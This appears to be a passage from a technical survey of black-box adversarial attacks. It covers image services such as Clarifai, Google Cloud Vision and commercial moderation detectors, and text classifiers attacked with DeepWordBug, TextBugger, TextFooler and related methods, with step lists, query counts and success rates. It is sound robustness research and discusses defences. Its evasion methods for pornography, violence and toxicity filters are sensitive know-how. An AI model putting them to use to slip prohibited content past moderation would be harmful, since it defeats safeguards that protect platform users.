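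These experiments also cast doubt on one explanation of transfer, that the gradients of the substitute and the target tend to have the same signs. Papernot and colleagues had found this on handwritten digits, but the gradients of the five ImageNet networks were almost at right angles to one another. The networks' decision boundaries still lay close together when Liu and colleagues plotted them on a plane through one photograph, so a step that goes well past one network's boundary will often cross the others' too.

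They sent Clarifai the 100 original photographs and 400 altered ones. Clarifai uses different labels from ImageNet, so the researchers judged for themselves whether its answers fitted the pictures. All its answers for the originals did. Most of the 200 untargeted examples fooled the service. The 200 targeted examples came from two sources:

| | Made on one network | Made on four networks |
|---|---|---|
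| Labels unrelated to the true content | 57% | 76% |
| Labels close to the target | 2% | 18% |
| Typical change per pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255 | 23.6 | 30.7 |

For a picture of a pug that the attack had aimed at "sea lion", for example, Clarifai's labels included "sea seal" and "ocean".

The examples made on four networks differed more from the originals, which may explain part of the rise from 57% to 76%. Larger changes are less likely to explain the rise from 2% to 18%, since they had not helped the targeted attacks on a single network in the laboratory. A typical change of 30.7 is 12% of the pixel range, while many later laboratory tests used an ℓ∞ limit that allowed no pixel value to change by more than 5%.

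### Attacks that queried Clarifai

Bhagoji and colleagues attacked two of Clarifai's moderation models by querying them directly. Both models returned a score for every category, so the researchers could use their gradient-estimation attack with grouped pixels. Against the model that detects unsafe images, the attack succeeded on 20 of 21 images (95.2%). Even if the images were a random sample, a result from so few would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 76%.

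The published example for the other model, which sorts images into several moderation categories, is a photograph of a drug and a syringe. After 197 queries, the model's answer changed from "drug" (score 1.0) to "safe" (score 0.67), although a person can still clearly see what the photograph shows.

Brendel and colleagues tried the Boundary Attack on two other Clarifai models, one for recognizing more than 500 brands and one for more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned scores for the names it found, but the attack used only the top name. The researchers counted a success if the service returned a different name or no name. This is easier than causing a wrong identification, because the service may fail to identify anything in a noisy picture.

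Brendel and colleagues show five altered images for each Clarifai model but report no success rate or number of queries. They found these models harder to attack than ImageNet networks such as VGG-19. For a few logos, the average squared change was about 10⁻⁷, as in the laboratory, but for most images it was between 0.001 and 0.01, which is 100 to 300 times as large in terms of distance. They still describe most of the altered images as nearly indistinguishable from the originals, with slightly noticeable noise in some. Without the query counts, one cannot tell whether the changes were larger because Clarifai's models were more robust or because the attacks stopped earlier.

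### A dog on the ski slope

Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision's general labelling model with the method they had designed for services that return only the top scores. They tried to make the service label a photograph of skiers as "dog". Its original labels included "skiing" and "ski" but not "dog", so the attack started from a photograph of a dog and altered it toward the photograph of the skiers.

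The final image still looked like the original image of the skiers, but its highest labels were "dog", at 91%, and "dog like mammal", at 87%. "Snow" came next, at 84%, followed by "arctic" and "winter", so the labels still described much of the scene. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 10% of its range, twice the limit in the laboratory tests.

Ilyas and colleagues call this the first targeted attack on the service. It shows that such an attack is possible, but a success rate can't be estimated from one image, and they do not report how many queries it took. In their laboratory test where the attacker saw only the top score, the median number of queries would cost about $74 at Google's price.

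*Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of this work, also describes an untargeted attack on a picture of a rifle. Ilyas and colleagues did not want to count a switch between similar labels, such as from "tabby cat" to "Persian cat", as an error, so their attack lowered the highest score among all gun-related labels instead of the score of a single label. Guo and colleagues later used their random search, SimBA, against the same service.

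### Image detectors at five companies

Li and colleagues studied services that screen images for prohibited content. Such a detector first finds the important parts of an image and then labels them, and it may include several models or human reviewers. It raises a warning when a score passes a threshold. The researchers tested pornography detectors from Baidu, Google, Alibaba, AWS and Azure, and detectors of violence or politicians from the companies that offered them.

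They collected 100 images for each topic and kept only those that a service clearly flagged, which left 30 to 95 images per test. Google clearly flagged only 30 of the 100 violent images and Baidu only 32, so about two thirds avoided a clear warning without any alteration. An attack counted as a success only if it changed the service's answer from prohibited to normal. A change from VERY_LIKELY to LIKELY did not count.

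The study used four kinds of attack:

- Ordinary distortion adds noise, changes the brightness or removes the colour.
- The random-pixel attack changes randomly chosen pixels in the main subject, such as a person or a face, which a separate model locates.
- Local search applies the greedy search of Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan to the subject's pixels.
- Boundary search adapts the Boundary Attack. It hides the subject and then restores the original pixels bit by bit, as long as the detector still accepts the image.

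| Attack | Success rate, depending on service and topic | Median queries per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distortion | about 100% | few or none |
| Random pixels in the subject | 8% to 96% | few or none |
| Local search | 19% to 100% | 50 to 618 |
| Boundary search | 36% to 91% | 240 to 1,710 |

The longest successful search took 2,820 queries. At the listed prices, no successful search would have cost more than about $1.62, and the researchers did all their tests within the free allowances.

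### How to read the 100% figures

The crudest attack had the highest success rate. Li and colleagues strengthened some distortions until the detector failed, and one kind of noise eventually worked on every image. Converting images to greyscale, a much milder change, fooled the detectors on between 0% and 84% of them. Converting them to pure black and white fooled the detectors on at least 88%, but the researchers concede that this makes the content of pornographic images much harder to see.

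They measured image quality partly by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises as the change to the image gets smaller, and treated 20 decibels as the lower end of the normal range. At 20 decibels, the typical change is a tenth of the pixel range. The images that Liu and colleagues made on four networks have a ratio of about 18 decibels.

Visible damage matters less here than in most image experiments, because a filter that misses a politician's face has failed if viewers can still recognize the politician, even when the grain is obvious. But Li and colleagues judged for themselves whether the content was recognizable and did not test this with other people.

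Local search gives stronger evidence than boundary search that changes people would not notice can fool a classifier. Against Baidu's violence detector, it succeeded on every image, changing an average of 38 pixels out of about 50,000. Boundary search left more visible damage, and the researchers counted its result only if it had restored more than 80% of the pixels.

The small samples also make some percentages unreliable. The paper reports that boundary search succeeded on 75% of Google's 30 violent images, but that would be 22.5 images. For random pixels on the same images, it gives a success rate of 8% in one place and zero in another.

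### Boundary search against a service without scores

Li and colleagues skipped local search on Google because its detector returns a word instead of a score. Boundary search still succeeded there on 75% of violent and 78% of pornographic images. The results for pornography show how it compares with services that return numbers:

| Service | Answer | Images | Local search | Boundary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
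| Azure | probability | 54 | 54% | 80% |
| Google | verbal rating | 90 | not run | 78% |
| Baidu | probability | 95 | 34% | 46% |
| Alibaba | score | 67 | 19% | 36% |

The paper states that both searches rely on confidence scores and that a service could hinder them by returning only labels. This is clearly true of local search, because changing one pixel rarely changes a verbal rating or a label.

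Boundary search depends much less on scores. It needs only the detector's decision to accept or reject each partly restored image, and uses the score to choose among accepted versions. If they all have the same rating, it can pick any of them and continue, though it may restore fewer pixels before it gets stuck.

The Google result therefore suggests that replacing numbers with words gives little protection against this kind of attack. It doesn't show what would happen with labels alone, because the ratings still distinguish VERY_UNLIKELY from UNLIKELY, and the paper doesn't explain how the attack used them. Brendel and colleagues' attack on Clarifai is more direct evidence about labels alone because it received only a name, but they published only a few examples. The comparison between companies is also weak evidence about the effect of scores, because the detectors differ in many other ways.

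### Defences and disclosure

Rounding is a milder way to hide information. Bhagoji and colleagues rounded the scores of their own networks to two decimals, and none of their gradient-estimation attacks then succeeded on more than 28% of images. They did not change the attacks' settings, so an attacker who adapted to the rounding might do better.

Li and colleagues doubt that rounding scores is enough to stop attacks, because AWS and Alibaba already return rough scores and the attacks still worked. But they did not run either search on AWS, because its free allowance was too small. Both searches had their lowest success rates on Alibaba's pornography detector, where the rough scores may have made the attacks harder.

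The researchers also doubt that query limits would work. More than half of the successful searches needed no more than 1,000 queries, and a strict limit would also affect legitimate customers, such as a website that screens its users' pictures and may send many queries in a short time. The free allowance at AWS did stop the researchers, but an attacker could buy another thousand queries for a dollar.

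Li and colleagues could test only one defence from outside the services, which was to filter the altered images before sending them. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated specks. It stopped local search and cut the success rate of random pixels to below 5% for pornography and by about half for the other topics. Boundary search lost only about 10%, because it starts by changing a whole region. Median filtering can also help the attacker. It raised the success rate of one kind of noise against Alibaba's pornography detector from 3% to 42%. They also report that filters make the detectors somewhat less accurate.

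The researchers could not test defences that require changing the model, such as training on adversarial examples. They reported the weaknesses to the companies, which responded positively, but the paper does not describe any fixes.

### Repeating and explaining the results

Other researchers cannot repeat these tests exactly. Anyone can rerun an attack on a downloaded network years later, but a company may have changed its service since the original test, and the old version is no longer available. If an old result cannot be reproduced, the company may have fixed the weakness, replaced the model for other reasons or only changed how it resizes images.

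It is equally hard to find out why an attack worked, because outsiders see only a service's answers. Random pixels fooled Baidu's detector on 88% of violent images but only 13% of pornographic ones. They fooled Google's detector on 8% of violent images and 59% of pornographic ones. Li and colleagues speculate that the companies have different priorities and that Chinese companies face stricter rules on pornography. Differences in training data, thresholds or the images themselves could also explain the results.

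Later tests do not settle whether the services have become more robust. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), an attack that used 20 substitute models succeeded against Google Cloud Vision on 91 of 100 photographs, using an average of 2.9 queries per image. It changed each pixel value by less than 5% of its range, about half the change that Ilyas and colleagues had allowed. But any change to the top label counted as a success. The service usually returns about ten labels for a picture, so the new top label may also have been correct.

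Clarifai's celebrity model did better in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022), which tested it with the company's permission. The attack tried to make the service recognize one celebrity as another and used about 20,000 queries per image. Across five pairs of celebrities, the service was more robust than the researchers' own face-recognition model. Neither test repeated an earlier attack on the same images, so better attacks could hide any improvement in the services.

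## Text experiments that use the model's scores, 2018 to 2020

From 2018, researchers also attacked text classifiers by editing the input and checking how the model's scores changed. They kept the general idea of the image attacks but had to replace most of the details, including what counts as a small change.

### Why image methods do not carry over

An image attack can change every pixel slightly without anyone noticing, but readers can see every change to a text, as *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) points out. Words are also separate symbols, with nothing halfway between "film" and "movie", so an attacker cannot take a small step along a gradient. Most classifiers convert each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, but a small change to these numbers rarely gives the embedding of another word.

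Choosing the word with the nearest embedding may not help either. In some embeddings "worst" and "better" are neighbours because they appear in similar sentences, but swapping one for the other reverses the meaning of a review. Changing a word can also change the correct answer. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of replacing "she" with "he" to fool a classifier that identifies gender. The classifier changes its answer, but the new answer is correct.

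*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) used edit distance, the number of letters inserted, deleted or substituted, instead of the ℓp distances used for images.

### Rank the words, then replace them

A text with W words and T possible replacements for each word has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020, *Searching for a Search Method*). A 20-word review with five replacements per word has about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. Many attacks avoid most of this search by first finding which words affect the classifier's output and then changing only those.

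Take an invented classifier that gives the review "A slow but truly charming film" a score of 0.90 for "positive" and 0.10 for "negative". The attacker deletes one word at a time and queries what is left:

| Deleted word | Score for "positive" | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| slow | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| but | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| truly | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| charming | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| film | 0.89 | 0.01 |

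The attacker starts with "charming" because deleting it lowers the score most. If "delightful" gives a score of 0.88, "lovely" 0.83 and "quaint" 0.58, the attacker keeps "quaint" and moves on to "truly". Replacing that with "genuinely" gives 0.57, "really" 0.55 and "honestly" 0.46, so the classifier labels "A slow but honestly quaint film" negative. The attack has used 13 queries, one for the original, six for the ranking and six for the replacements. Three replacements for each of the six words would have given 4,095 altered versions to test.

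The ranking depends on scores. If the model returned only labels, it would return "positive" for all six deletions, a problem that Maheshwary and colleagues later had to work around.

### DeepWordBug misspells the important words

Gao and colleagues introduced this two-step design in January 2018 with DeepWordBug. They tried several ways to rank words. One replaces each word with a marker for an unknown word and measures how far the score falls. Another takes the text from the word to the end and compares its score with and without the word. For "charming", it subtracts the score of "film" from the score of "charming film".

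DeepWordBug then misspells the top-ranked words by swapping two neighbouring letters or by substituting, deleting or inserting one. People can usually still read the misspelled word, but a classifier with a fixed dictionary treats it as unknown. All four edits therefore have nearly the same effect on such a classifier.

When the attack made up to 30 letter edits per text, an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, lost an average of 68% of its accuracy across eight collections. On spam e-mails, which averaged 190 words, its accuracy fell from 96.4% to 25.8%. When the attack misspelled randomly chosen words, accuracy fell only to 67.8%. A network that reads letters lost 48% of its accuracy on average.

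News items in one of the collections averaged 41 words, so with thirty edits the attack could misspell about three quarters of the words in an average item. The LSTM's accuracy on these items fell from 90.5% to 21.3% under the attack, but only to 89.3% with random misspellings. That difference is hard to explain if both attacks used all their edits, because any two sets of 30 words from a 41-word item share at least 19 words.

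### A genetic search over synonyms

Alzantot and colleagues' attack replaces whole words, which it picks at random instead of ranking them. It is more likely to pick words with many close neighbours in an embedding adjusted to bring synonyms together. It takes the word's eight nearest neighbours within a set distance, keeps the four that a language model scores as most plausible in the sentence, and chooses the one that most raises the score of the attacker's target class.

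The attack repeats this to create 60 altered versions of the text. If none fools the classifier, it combines pairs of versions, favouring those with higher scores. For each new version, it picks every word at random from one of the two parents, then makes one more replacement. It continues for up to 20 generations.

Against an LSTM that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, the attack succeeded on 97% of reviews and changed an average of 14.7% of the words. In one review, replacing "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying" and changing two other words changed the label from negative, with 78% confidence, to positive, with 60%. A greedy attack that made the same kind of replacement without a population succeeded on only 52% of reviews.

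They also attacked a classifier trained on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, which decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attack could change only the second sentence, and at most 25% of its words. That sentence averages nine words, so the attack could usually change only two, yet it succeeded on 70% of pairs. The limit for film reviews was 20%, so the invented example above, which changes two words out of six, would not have been allowed.

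Genetic searches are still in use. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes GAversary, which picks words at random and uses word embeddings to keep the replacements similar in meaning.

### TextBugger and commercial services

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) combines misspellings with word replacement. To save work on long texts, it first submits each sentence separately and begins with the one that receives the highest score for the original label. It then ranks the words in that sentence by how much deleting each one lowers the score. For each word, it tries four kinds of misspelling and one replacement by a similar word, and keeps whichever lowers the score most. DeepWordBug makes each edit without comparing alternatives.

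The researchers tested the attack on nine online sentiment services and one downloaded model. It succeeded on 66% to 100% of IMDB reviews, depending on the system, and changed 1.2% to 8.9% of the words. DeepWordBug changed 10% of the words and succeeded on 10% to 80% of the reviews. The paper reports running times instead of query counts, so the attack's efficiency is hard to compare with that of other attacks.

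The TextBugger paper also tested its attack on five toxic-content detectors, including two trained for the study on a company's platform or software. On Wikipedia comments labelled by human raters, the attack's success rate ranged from 58% to 82%. Against Google's Perspective service it was 60%, compared with 34% for DeepWordBug. Running a spelling checker on the altered comments first reduced TextBugger's success rate to between 15% and 43% across the five detectors. The checker corrected fewer than 10% of the whole-word replacements, because these were correctly spelled. The companies said they would fix the weaknesses in their next versions.

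### PWWS and TextFooler

In 2019, Ren and colleagues' PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) changed the ranking to account for the available replacements. It multiplies a word's importance by the largest fall in the score that any of its synonyms can produce. If replacing "charming" with an unknown-word marker has the same effect as deleting it, the product is 0.35 × 0.32, or 0.11. If the thesaurus had no synonym for "charming", the product would be zero and the attack would start with another word. The disadvantage is that the attacker must test the synonyms of every word before changing any. In tests by Zang and colleagues, PWWS succeeded against BERT on 73% of film reviews and 53% of sentence pairs. BERT is a large language model that Google trained on general text and that researchers adapt to particular tasks.

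TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) presented in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, ranks words by deletion. If F_Y(X) is the score of the true class Y for text X, and X∖w is the text without word w, the importance of w is

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

as long as the label stays the same. If the deletion changes the label to another class Z, the importance also includes the rise in that class's score:

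I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)].

With two classes, the second bracket equals the first, so the importance doubles. If deleting "charming" had lowered the positive score to 0.40, the label would have changed and the word's importance would be 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00.

After ranking the words and removing common ones such as "the", TextFooler takes them in order:

1. Collect up to 50 words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of more than 0.7 with the original word. The embeddings come from earlier work that pushed synonyms together and antonyms apart.
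2. Discard any candidate that is a different part of speech, such as a noun that would replace a verb.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the text. Keep it only if the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a whole passage into one list of numbers, gives the new text a high enough similarity score.
4. Check the target's answers for the remaining candidates. If any of them changes the label, choose the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stop.
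5. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers the true class's score most, provided that it does lower it, and go on to the next word.

Jin and colleagues attacked several networks. These are their results for BERT:

| Texts | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI sentence pairs | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MR, one-sentence film reviews | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
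| AG's News, topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake-news detection | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

On the short film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, so the attack fooled it on about 87% of the reviews it had classified correctly. Longer texts need more queries, though fewer per word. The fake-news detector kept the highest accuracy because it was easy to make real news look fake but much harder to make fake news look real.

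To test the ranking, Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words in random order. BERT's accuracy on the short film reviews after the attack was 68.3%, compared with 11.5% with the ranking. Yoo and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They let the attack continue until it had tried every word, and it succeeded on 48.8% of the same kind of review with random order and 53.6% with deletion ranking. The ranking therefore seems to matter mainly when the attacker may change only a few words. Random order also saves the queries used for ranking, which were 10 of an average of 59 in that test.

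### Particle swarm search and more replacements

Zang and colleagues changed both the source of replacements and the search. They used HowNet, a dictionary that describes words by their sememes, the smallest units of meaning. One word can replace another if both are the same part of speech and a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. This gave an average of 11 to 14 replacements per word, compared with about three from the thesaurus WordNet or from embeddings filtered by a language model. WordNet had no synonym for "pie" in one review, while HowNet offered more than 60 replacements, including "cheese" and "popcorn". Such replacements may leave the sentiment of a review unchanged, even though they are not synonyms in the ordinary sense.

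Their search, particle swarm optimization, also works with 60 altered versions of the text. Each version tends to copy words from its own best form so far and from the best version found by any of them. Early on, the versions copy mostly from their own best forms, and later mostly from the overall best. Random replacements keep the search from settling on one version too soon.

Against BERT, the attack succeeded on 98.7% of IMDB reviews and 78.9% of SNLI pairs. Zang and colleagues also tested combinations of replacement sources and searches. These are the success rates against BERT on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences:

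| Source of replacements | Greedy search | Genetic search | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and language model | 56.2% | 66.2% | 74.4% |
| WordNet | 64.6% | 78.4% | 80.9% |
| HowNet | 74.8% | unclear | 91.2% |

The greedy search with WordNet is PWWS, and the genetic search with embeddings is the attack by Alzantot and colleagues. All six of the paper's figures for HowNet with the genetic search are identical to those for embeddings with the particle swarm, probably by mistake. In the other results, the choice of replacements matters about as much as the search. With the particle swarm, changing from embeddings to HowNet raised the success rate by 17 percentage points, and with HowNet, changing from greedy search to the particle swarm raised it by 16.

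The particle swarm needs many queries, however. Yoo and colleagues compared it with deletion ranking on Yelp reviews, using HowNet replacements for both. The particle swarm succeeded 96.6% of the time with an average of 62,346 queries, while deletion ranking succeeded 91.9% of the time with an average of 364.

### Replacements from a language model

A thesaurus or an embedding gives the same candidates for a word wherever it appears. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor", where a synonym list may suggest replacing "poor" with "broke". In 2020, two groups used BERT to find replacements that fit the sentence. BERT was trained to fill in hidden words, so it can suggest words for any position in a text. The attacker runs a separate copy of BERT, so generating suggestions requires no queries to the target.

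*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) hides each word in turn to rank the words by importance, then uses BERT to predict likely replacements for the important ones. The original word stays visible during prediction because, if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT might predict "dog" as readily as a synonym. Even with the word visible, BERT does not reliably distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment classifiers the attack removes antonyms with a separate dictionary.

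They compared their attack with TextFooler and the genetic attack on fine-tuned BERT classifiers:

| Attack | Yelp: accuracy after | Words changed | Queries | IMDB: accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| TextFooler | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Genetic attack | 31.0% | 10.1% | 6,137 | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |

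BERT-Attack reduced accuracy slightly more than TextFooler did, while changing fewer words and using less than half as many queries. The genetic attack's IMDB figures come from only 50 reviews.

Garg and Ramakrishnan's attack, BAE, hides the word it replaces from BERT, which may then turn "the food was good" into "the food was bad". BAE therefore checks sentence similarity and, for sentiment tasks, removes antonyms. Its main addition is the option to insert a new word next to an important one, which leaves the original words in place. On the short film reviews, replacement alone reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy to 44.1%, a weaker result than TextFooler's 30.7% in the same test. Replacing a word and then inserting another beside it reduced accuracy to 19.2%.

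### Why success rates from different papers cannot be ranked

TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on the same collection of short film reviews to 30.7% in Garg and Ramakrishnan's test and 11.5% in Jin and colleagues' original test. Each group trained its own classifier, and the two may have set the similarity checks differently. TextFooler's own setting is uncertain, because Jin and colleagues give 0.7 as the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement, while *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives 0.5.

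Such settings determine which texts the attack may try. In the invented review, a slightly stricter limit might exclude "quaint". The best remaining word would be "lovely", with a score of 0.83, and changing "truly" would probably not be enough to flip the label. When Jin and colleagues removed the sentence-similarity check, BERT's accuracy under attack on short film reviews fell from 11.5% to 6.2%, and the attack used fewer queries. But it accepted worse replacements, such as "diction" for "expressive".

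Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but required the changed words and sentences to be more similar to the originals, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. They also found that TextFooler's reported advantage over the genetic attack came from its looser limits. When both attacks had the same limits, the genetic search succeeded more often.

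The source of replacements can matter just as much. Yoo and colleagues ran the same deletion-ranking search against BERT on short film reviews with three sources, each with its own similarity checks. The search succeeded on 17.0% of reviews with embeddings, 53.6% with HowNet and 54.0% with WordNet. A new attack with a new source of words can therefore appear to have a better search when it only has more words to choose from. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library, separates the search, the replacements and the limits, so researchers can change one and keep the others fixed.

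A higher success rate may not mean more useful adversarial texts. Zang and colleagues loosened the limits on the genetic attack against BERT, which raised its success rate on SST-2 from 66.2% to 83.5%. But the share of successful texts that kept their original sentiment, according to human raters, fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attacks that both succeeded and kept the sentiment, which was about 49% before the change and 47% after it. Against an LSTM, the same calculation gives a rise from 44% to 54%, much smaller than the rise in the success rate from 67.7% to 90.3%.

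## Text experiments that use only the predicted label, 2020

An attacker who sees only labels can no longer rank words or compare replacements. In the earlier "charming film" example, replacing "charming" with either "quaint" or "lovely" leaves the label "positive", so the attacker cannot tell which replacement is better.

Label-only attacks on text get around this by searching among whole sentences, testing shorter texts whose labels change more easily, or starting from a text the classifier already gets wrong.

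### Searching with a sentence generator

In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) searched a space that allows small steps. They trained a generator G, which turns a list of 100 numbers into a sentence, and an inverter, which turns a sentence into such a list. The attacker converts the original sentence x into its list z′, makes many small random changes to z′, and queries the classifier f with the sentences G produces from the changed lists. If all the labels are still correct, the attacker tries larger changes. The attack returns G(z*), where z* is the list closest to z′, among those tried, for which f(G(z*)) ≠ f(x). A second version, which starts with a wide range and narrows it, was about four times as fast.

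One test of the attack used sentence pairs from SNLI. In one pair, the first sentence describes a man grilling and the second, "The man is walking his dog", contradicts it. Changing the second sentence to "The person is walking a dog" made an LSTM classify it as implied by the first. Fooling a more accurate classifier took a larger change, to "A man is winning a race", which no longer resembles the original. The generator produces plausible sentences, but they may not keep the original meaning. The attacker also needs a large collection of similar sentences to train the generator, though the sentences don't need labels.

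Maheshwary and colleagues later listed a success rate of 69.6% for this attack. Zhao and colleagues report 69.6% as the accuracy of their LSTM on unaltered sentences, so the figure may not be a success rate.

### TextDecepter tests shorter texts

Saxena (2020), in *TextDecepter*, replaced individual words and used parts of the text to judge the replacements:

1. Query each sentence separately. Set aside the sentences that get a different label from the whole text.
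2. Join those sentences into one text and add one of the remaining sentences. If the label returns to the original one, the added sentence is important. Then try the sentences that are left in pairs, in threes and so on.
3. Go through the words of the most important sentences first, giving priority to parts of speech such as adjectives.
4. Try synonyms for each word. Prefer one that flips the whole text, then one that flips its sentence, then one that flips a combined text from step 2.
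5. Once the whole text has the wrong label, restore every original word that can return without correcting the label.

The method assumes that each sentence pushes the classifier toward one label or the other by some amount, and that these amounts add up. Suppose the hidden amounts for an invented review are as follows, with a positive total giving the label "positive":

| Text | Hidden total | Label |
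|---|---|---|
| The story drags. | −2 | negative |
| The acting is superb. | +3 | positive |
| I loved the music. | +1 | positive |
| all three sentences | +2 | positive |
| story and acting | +1 | positive |
| story and music | −1 | negative |

Adding the sentence about acting changes the combined text's label back to "positive", so the attack starts with that sentence. If replacing "superb" with "decent" lowers the score by 1.5 points, the full review falls to +0.5 and the acting sentence to +1.5, and neither label changes. But the text that combines story and acting falls to −0.5, and its label changes to "negative". The attacker now knows that "decent" helps and keeps it. Replacing "loved" with "liked", which lowers the score by another 0.8 points, then changes the full review's label to "negative".

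Real classifiers don't necessarily add sentences up in this way. "Critics called it a masterpiece" is positive on its own but not when followed by "They were wrong". The ranking can also take a lot of computation because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of sentences, from 1,023 for ten sentences to more than a million for twenty. However, the attack often needs to try only a few of them.

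Saxena tested the attack on the same 1,000 examples per collection that Jin and colleagues had used for TextFooler. WordCNN is a small convolutional network that reads words:

| Target | Reviews | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate | Words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordCNN | MR | 78.0% | 18.9% | 75.8% | 12.1% | 133 |
| LSTM | MR | 80.7% | 18.9% | 76.6% | 12.2% | 123 |
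| BERT | MR | 90.4% | 42.3% | 53.2% | 15.6% | 190 |
| Google's language service | MR | 76.4% | 16.6% | 78.3% | 11.8% | 127 |
| WordCNN | IMDB | 89.4% | 17.3% | 80.6% | 3.1% | 1,369 |
| LSTM | IMDB | 90.3% | 32.5% | 64.0% | 2.8% | 1,918 |
| BERT | IMDB | 88.3% | 30.9% | 65.0% | 2.1% | 1,720 |

The paper states that the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time against every model. That is true of these results, where a replacement only had to be the same broad part of speech as the original word. With a stricter filter that also checked details such as verb tense, the success rate against BERT on MR was 49.2%.

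Google's service returns scores, but TextDecepter did not use them. Its success rate against the service was still higher than the 67.3% reported for DeepWordBug, which uses scores, though lower than TextBugger's 86.9%. In one example, changing "strange and beautiful film" to "strange and resplendent film" turned Google's label from positive to negative. The lack of scores was a greater disadvantage against the LSTM on IMDB, where TextFooler and the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues had succeeded on at least 97% of reviews.

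Testing replacements on shorter texts made the attack much more effective. It reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 30.9%, compared with 63.2% when the attack accepted only replacements that flipped the label of the whole review. Without the shorter texts, a single replacement had to flip the label by itself, so one synonym was enough to fool BERT on about 28% of the reviews it had classified correctly. On MR, accuracy was 42.4% with the shorter texts and 75% without them. The difference on MR is surprising because most MR reviews are one sentence long and should have no shorter texts to test, unless the program splits sentences further.

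### A genetic search that starts with the wrong label

Maheshwary and colleagues published their attack in December 2020 and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2021. It looks for the altered text X* that is most similar in meaning to the original X while still getting the wrong label:

maximize S(X, X*) subject to F(X*) ≠ F(X).

F is the classifier, and S is the similarity according to the Universal Sentence Encoder, which the attacker can run without querying the target. The attack has three stages:

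1. **Random start.** Replace randomly chosen words with random synonyms until the label flips. Give up if it has not flipped after 30% of the words have changed.
2. **Restoring words.** Put each original word back on its own and note which restorations leave the label wrong. Then make those restorations one after another, starting with the one that gives the highest similarity, and stop before the label becomes correct.
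3. **Genetic search.** Look for better synonyms for the words that are still different, and combine the resulting texts.

Take the invented sentence "The plot is thin, but the lead actor gives a warm and funny performance". The attacker can see the labels and compute the similarities:

| Stage | Replacements in the text | Label | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | none | positive | 1.00 |
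| random start | storyline, performer, tepid, odd | negative | 0.62 |
| words restored | tepid, odd | negative | 0.74 |
| better synonym for "warm" | cordial, odd | negative | 0.80 |
| better synonym for "funny" | tepid, comical | negative | 0.82 |
| last two texts combined | cordial, comical | negative | 0.89 |

The label flips at the fourth random replacement. Restoring "plot" and "actor" leaves the label negative, but restoring either "warm" or "funny" would make it positive again. The genetic search tries other synonyms for "warm" and picks "cordial", the most similar one that keeps the label negative. It does the same for "funny". It then creates a new text by taking each word at random from one of the two improved versions. The attack keeps the new text because the classifier labels it negative, even though "a cordial and comical performance" is still praise.

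The full attack keeps a population of 30 texts for up to 100 generations. It chooses parents with probability proportional to exp(S), so more similar texts have more offspring. Alzantot and colleagues instead favoured texts with higher scores.

These are the results on reviews, news and questions. Each cell gives the classifier's accuracy before and after the attack, followed by the share of words changed:

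| Texts | BERT | LSTM | WordCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR, film reviews | 86.0% to 7.4%; 10.7% | 80.7% to 2.8%; 12.2% | 78.0% to 2.5%; 11.9% |
| IMDB, film reviews | 90.0% to 1.1%; 3.1% | 89.8% to 0.2%; 2.9% | 89.2% to 0.0%; 2.8% |
| Yelp, reviews | 96.5% to 5.2%; 6.4% | 95.0% to 3.2%; 6.7% | 93.8% to 1.1%; 6.4% |
| AG's News, topics | 94.2% to 5.8%; 12.2% | 91.3% to 4.1%; 12.9% | 91.5% to 1.0%; 10.2% |
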